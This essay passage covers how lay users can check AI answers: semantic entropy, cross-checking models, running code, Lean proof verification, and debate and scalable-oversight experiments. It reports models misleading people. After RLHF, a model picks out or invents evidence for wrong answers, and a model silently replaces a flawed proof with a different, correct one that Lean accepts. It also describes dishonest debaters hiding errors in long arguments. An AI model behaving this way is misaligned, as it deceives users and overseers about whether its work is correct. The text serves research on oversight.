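Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including trivia, biomedical questions and arithmetic word problems. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it gave the wrong answer the higher score about 79% of the time. The success rate was 69% for entropy that treated every different wording as a different answer, and 70% for P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer. A lay user can apply the method by checking whether the model's answers mean the same thing, though this sometimes takes knowledge of the subject when the answers are technical.

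As Farquhar and colleagues state, the method catches only errors that vary. If a model answers "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia, the semantic entropy is zero and the answer is still wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) suggests that missing knowledge is not the only cause of such errors. It found that models sometimes gave wrong answers with high certainty even though they could answer the same question correctly under a different prompt. Repetition is least likely to expose these errors, which include common misconceptions that an expert would recognise at once.

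### Asking a second model

A second model could catch errors that the first makes consistently, if the second makes different errors. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, their errors are independent, and each picks at random among the three wrong options when it errs. Both will give the right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time. If a user accepts only the answers on which the models agree, about 98% of those answers will be right.

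Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time, and that two wrong models choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. They agree on the right answer for 72% of the questions and on a wrong one for 7.2%, so only 91% of their shared answers are right. The error rate among accepted answers is more than four times higher than before, even though the agreement looks just as reassuring.

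In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Shared training text is a likely reason, since developers who collect text from the web will all collect its common misconceptions.

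Disagreement between models is more informative, because at least one of them must be wrong, but it does not tell a lay user which one. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results from the hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts the company released in October 2026. The model called it "a serious hallucination". The manuscript may be wrong, or GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed to follow a stronger model's proof. Someone who doesn't know the relevant mathematics learns only that the question needs a specialist.

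A second model is more useful if it points to a specific error the user can check. Most people can check "clause 4 contradicts clause 9" by reading the two clauses, but "this contract is badly drafted" gives them nothing specific to check.

### Running the result

Users can check some answers by trying them. Someone who asks for a program to rename a folder of photographs by date can run it and see whether the names are right, without understanding the code. This is probably a large part of why people who had never coded, such as Mollick's executive students, could build working prototypes with a model.

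A test covers only the cases it tries. If a bug affects one input in 1,000, the program will pass 100 random tests about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) increased the number of tests in a popular benchmark of programming problems about eightyfold. Many AI-written programs that had passed the original tests failed the larger set.

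Choosing which cases to test also takes knowledge. A payroll program might calculate ordinary months correctly but mishandle an employee who leaves mid-month, a case a bookkeeper would think to try. The user also has to know what the right output is, because a spreadsheet with last year's tax rate still runs without an error message.

Security flaws are harder to detect by running the program, because it behaves normally until somebody attacks it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues found that people who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The study used an early assistant, but flaws of this kind would be hidden in the same way if a newer one had written the code.

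### Letting a computer check a proof

Mathematics has the strongest substitute for an expert reader. A person or a model can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Mathematicians wanted such a check well before language models could write proofs. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts the case of Tom Hales, whose proof about the densest way to pack spheres ran to hundreds of pages and relied on large computer calculations. After years of review, referees at a leading journal could not certify the whole proof, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

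On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written largely by a model it had not released. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it was providing Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. It also warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

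OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also corrected 14 more manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

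Three withdrawals out of 722 do not show that the error rate is low, because hardly anyone had read most of the manuscripts. According to the later Infobae article, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be correct or repairable, but also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that Lean had not checked.

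Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. If a translator accidentally adds an assumption that nothing can satisfy, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

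This remaining job can be very small. One manuscript rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, in a region where nobody had managed to before. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's shared library, so, as Leech and colleagues point out, there is little room for a mistranslation. A mathematician can read the statement in minutes. A lay person still can't judge it, but she can more reasonably trust several mathematicians who have read nine lines than one who has skimmed 199 pages.

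Other manuscripts offer no such shortcut. One claims to settle a famous question about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof takes 62 pages and depends on two other new results from the same release, neither of which had been confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A specialist who checked the whole proof would still have to take those two results on trust. The sign error had already spread this way from one manuscript to two others.

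### When the checked proof is a different proof

A Lean check may also say little about the argument that people actually read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. This is true, but they wrote a false proof of it, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof. The model silently found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. A student who saw only that the program had accepted "her" proof would conclude that her algebra was right.

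Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known mathematical result, a September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One inequality in the written paper limits the size of a function and its derivatives using up to four further derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs five, so it is a weaker claim, and its proof uses a slightly different calculation. Elsewhere, an inequality and the argument for it both differ between the two versions.

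They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So the theorem is better supported than the paper that explains it. This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who reuses an intermediate step from the paper could be relying on a step that no computer has checked.

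Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve all the ambiguities in written mathematics. This worst-case result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't establish how often a good one would make mistakes on ordinary papers.

Astra helped document one of the mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues asked it about the lemma containing the four-derivative inequality, it reported the discrepancy in under four minutes, with page numbers in the paper and line numbers in the code that they could look up. Because they had told the model which lemma worried them, they supplied much of the expertise themselves.

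Formal proof covers a small part of expert work. No equivalent of Lean exists for deciding whether a patient needs a scan or a clause will hold up in court, because neither answer can be derived from agreed axioms. Even in mathematics, a formal check can't determine whether a result was worth proving. The earlier Infobae article reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant. Checking also requires access to the proof. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another famous problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered it. Nobody else can check the proof until the committee releases it.

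### Helping non-experts to judge

When a computer can't check an answer, a model might help people judge it by questioning it or by arguing both sides. AI safety researchers study this as scalable oversight, so that people can supervise models that know more than they do. Their experiments are useful here because the judge in them also knows less than the model.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people without the relevant expertise two kinds of multiple-choice question. Some came from exams in specialist subjects, and others were about a long text that the participants had too little time to read properly. Participants could discuss each question with a chatbot they knew was unreliable. With the chatbot, they did substantially better than they did alone, and also better than the model did alone, so the user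 gap was negative, unlike in most of the medical trials.

The multiple-choice format may account for part of the difference. The exam question already contained the relevant details, and the participants could prompt the model for an argument for each of the four options and compare the arguments. A patient with a headache has no list of options guaranteed to include the right one.

In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposing answers and a judge picks the more convincing side. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an equally able opponent is looking for its weak points. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about long stories that only the debaters could read. Judges saw the debaters' arguments and quotations, and software marked which quotations appeared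 in the story.

Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help, when they could do little more than guess from the question. The researchers also made debaters more persuasive without further training, for example by sampling several arguments and using the most convincing one, and judges chose the right answer more often with these debaters. The result is encouraging, but the judges were at an unusual disadvantage because they lacked a text, and a verified quotation can supply the decisive part of it. Their problem differs from that of a person who has the whole text of a tax code but does not understand it.

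*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debates between stronger models, with weaker models as judges. Compared with answering alone, judges did better with debate when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the debaters were more capable but had the same information as the judges. Having a single model argue for an answer that might be wrong is closer to how people use a chatbot, and debate consistently did better than that.

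In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, rather than on stories as in earlier work. People with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judged the claims several percentage points more accurately after two models had argued opposite sides than after consulting one model. A user can imitate this by asking one model for the best case against its own answer, though the experiments do not show how well that works when nobody has set up the two sides in advance.

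Debate has a known weakness with long arguments. Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported that in their experiments with human debaters, a dishonest side could build an argument from many plausible steps with an error somewhere among them. The honest side could be confident that the conclusion was false and still fail to find the error, so the judge had no way to decide. Expert work contains many long arguments like this, such as a 62-page proof.

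### Wrong answers that convince people

All these methods assume that a judge can find signs that an answer is wrong. Training on human approval might remove those signs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. If raters miss an error, the model gets the same reward as for a correct answer, so training can favour errors that raters are likely to miss.

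*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) looked for this effect in 150 hours of experiments with people. Participants had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct program. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing participants but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted rose by 24% on the passages and 18% on the programs. On the passages, the trained model picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, and partly wrong ones still passed the simple tests that participants wrote for them.

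We can estimate the possible damage using the rule for accepted answers. Suppose a lay user accepts 80% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, 89% of the answers she accepts are right. If training raises the share of wrong answers she accepts to 60%, that figure falls to 84%, and her gain from checking drops from about 9 percentage points to about 4.

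The evidence for the effect is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiments and found major bugs, which they believe made the training unrealistic and made it unusually easy for the model to earn rewards without doing the task. After fixing the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call their evidence partial because they did not redo the whole study, but they think the bugs alone are serious enough to threaten its conclusions.

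The size of the effect is therefore unknown, and it may not occur in ordinary RLHF at all. The incentive is real, but whether it matters in practice depends on how good the raters are and how much they check.

A model can also mislead people without being trained to. Experts often judge unfamiliar work partly by whether the writer uses the terminology correctly, because among people that skill usually comes with understanding. Language models can have the skill without the understanding. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician, helped run First Proof, a challenge in which AI systems attempted research problems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that he was struck by how hard it was to check the results. Of one kind of error he said, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" If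 fluent terminology can mislead a specialist, a lay reader has even less reason to treat it as a sign of quality.

### Easy, costly and late checks

How far someone can rely on a model outside her own subject depends largely on the task. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Anyone with a calculator can multiply two numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a third. A user can see whether a formula sorts her spreadsheet, and someone who has forgotten the word for a fear of heights will recognise it when she sees it. For tasks like these, a model that is wrong half the time can still be useful, because the user can spot a wrong answer and try again.

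Other answers can be checked at a price. A market analysis may need a day with its sources, and a contract may need a lawyer. Paying for the check makes sense if it costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent:

cost of check < chance of error × share of errors caught × loss from an error

Suppose a tenant would lose $2,000 if a model's advice is wrong, the chance of that is 10%, and a lawyer would catch 90% of such errors. The lawyer's check is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $180 to her, so paying a lawyer $150 is worthwhile. If she would lose only $1,000, the check would be worth $90, which is less than the fee. The 10% is the weakest part of this calculation because a person who doesn't know the subject has few ways to estimate it.

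Users can sometimes ask for an answer in a form that is easier to check. If the tenant asks the model to name the section of the law it relies on, she can read that section herself or ask a free advice line one precise question.

Errors in the remaining answers become apparent only when they cause harm. Examples include a wrong dose, an undersized beam, advice to sleep off a thunderclap headache, and a security flaw in a program that works. Asking again or asking a second model may expose some errors, but not a misconception that both models share. Someone who knows the subject needs to check these answers before anybody acts on them.

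A small trial can sometimes let people check an answer they couldn't otherwise judge. A gardener who is unsure about a model's recipe for a spray can try it on one plant and wait a week before treating the whole bed. A patient who needs a single dose tonight can't run such a trial and should ask a pharmacist.
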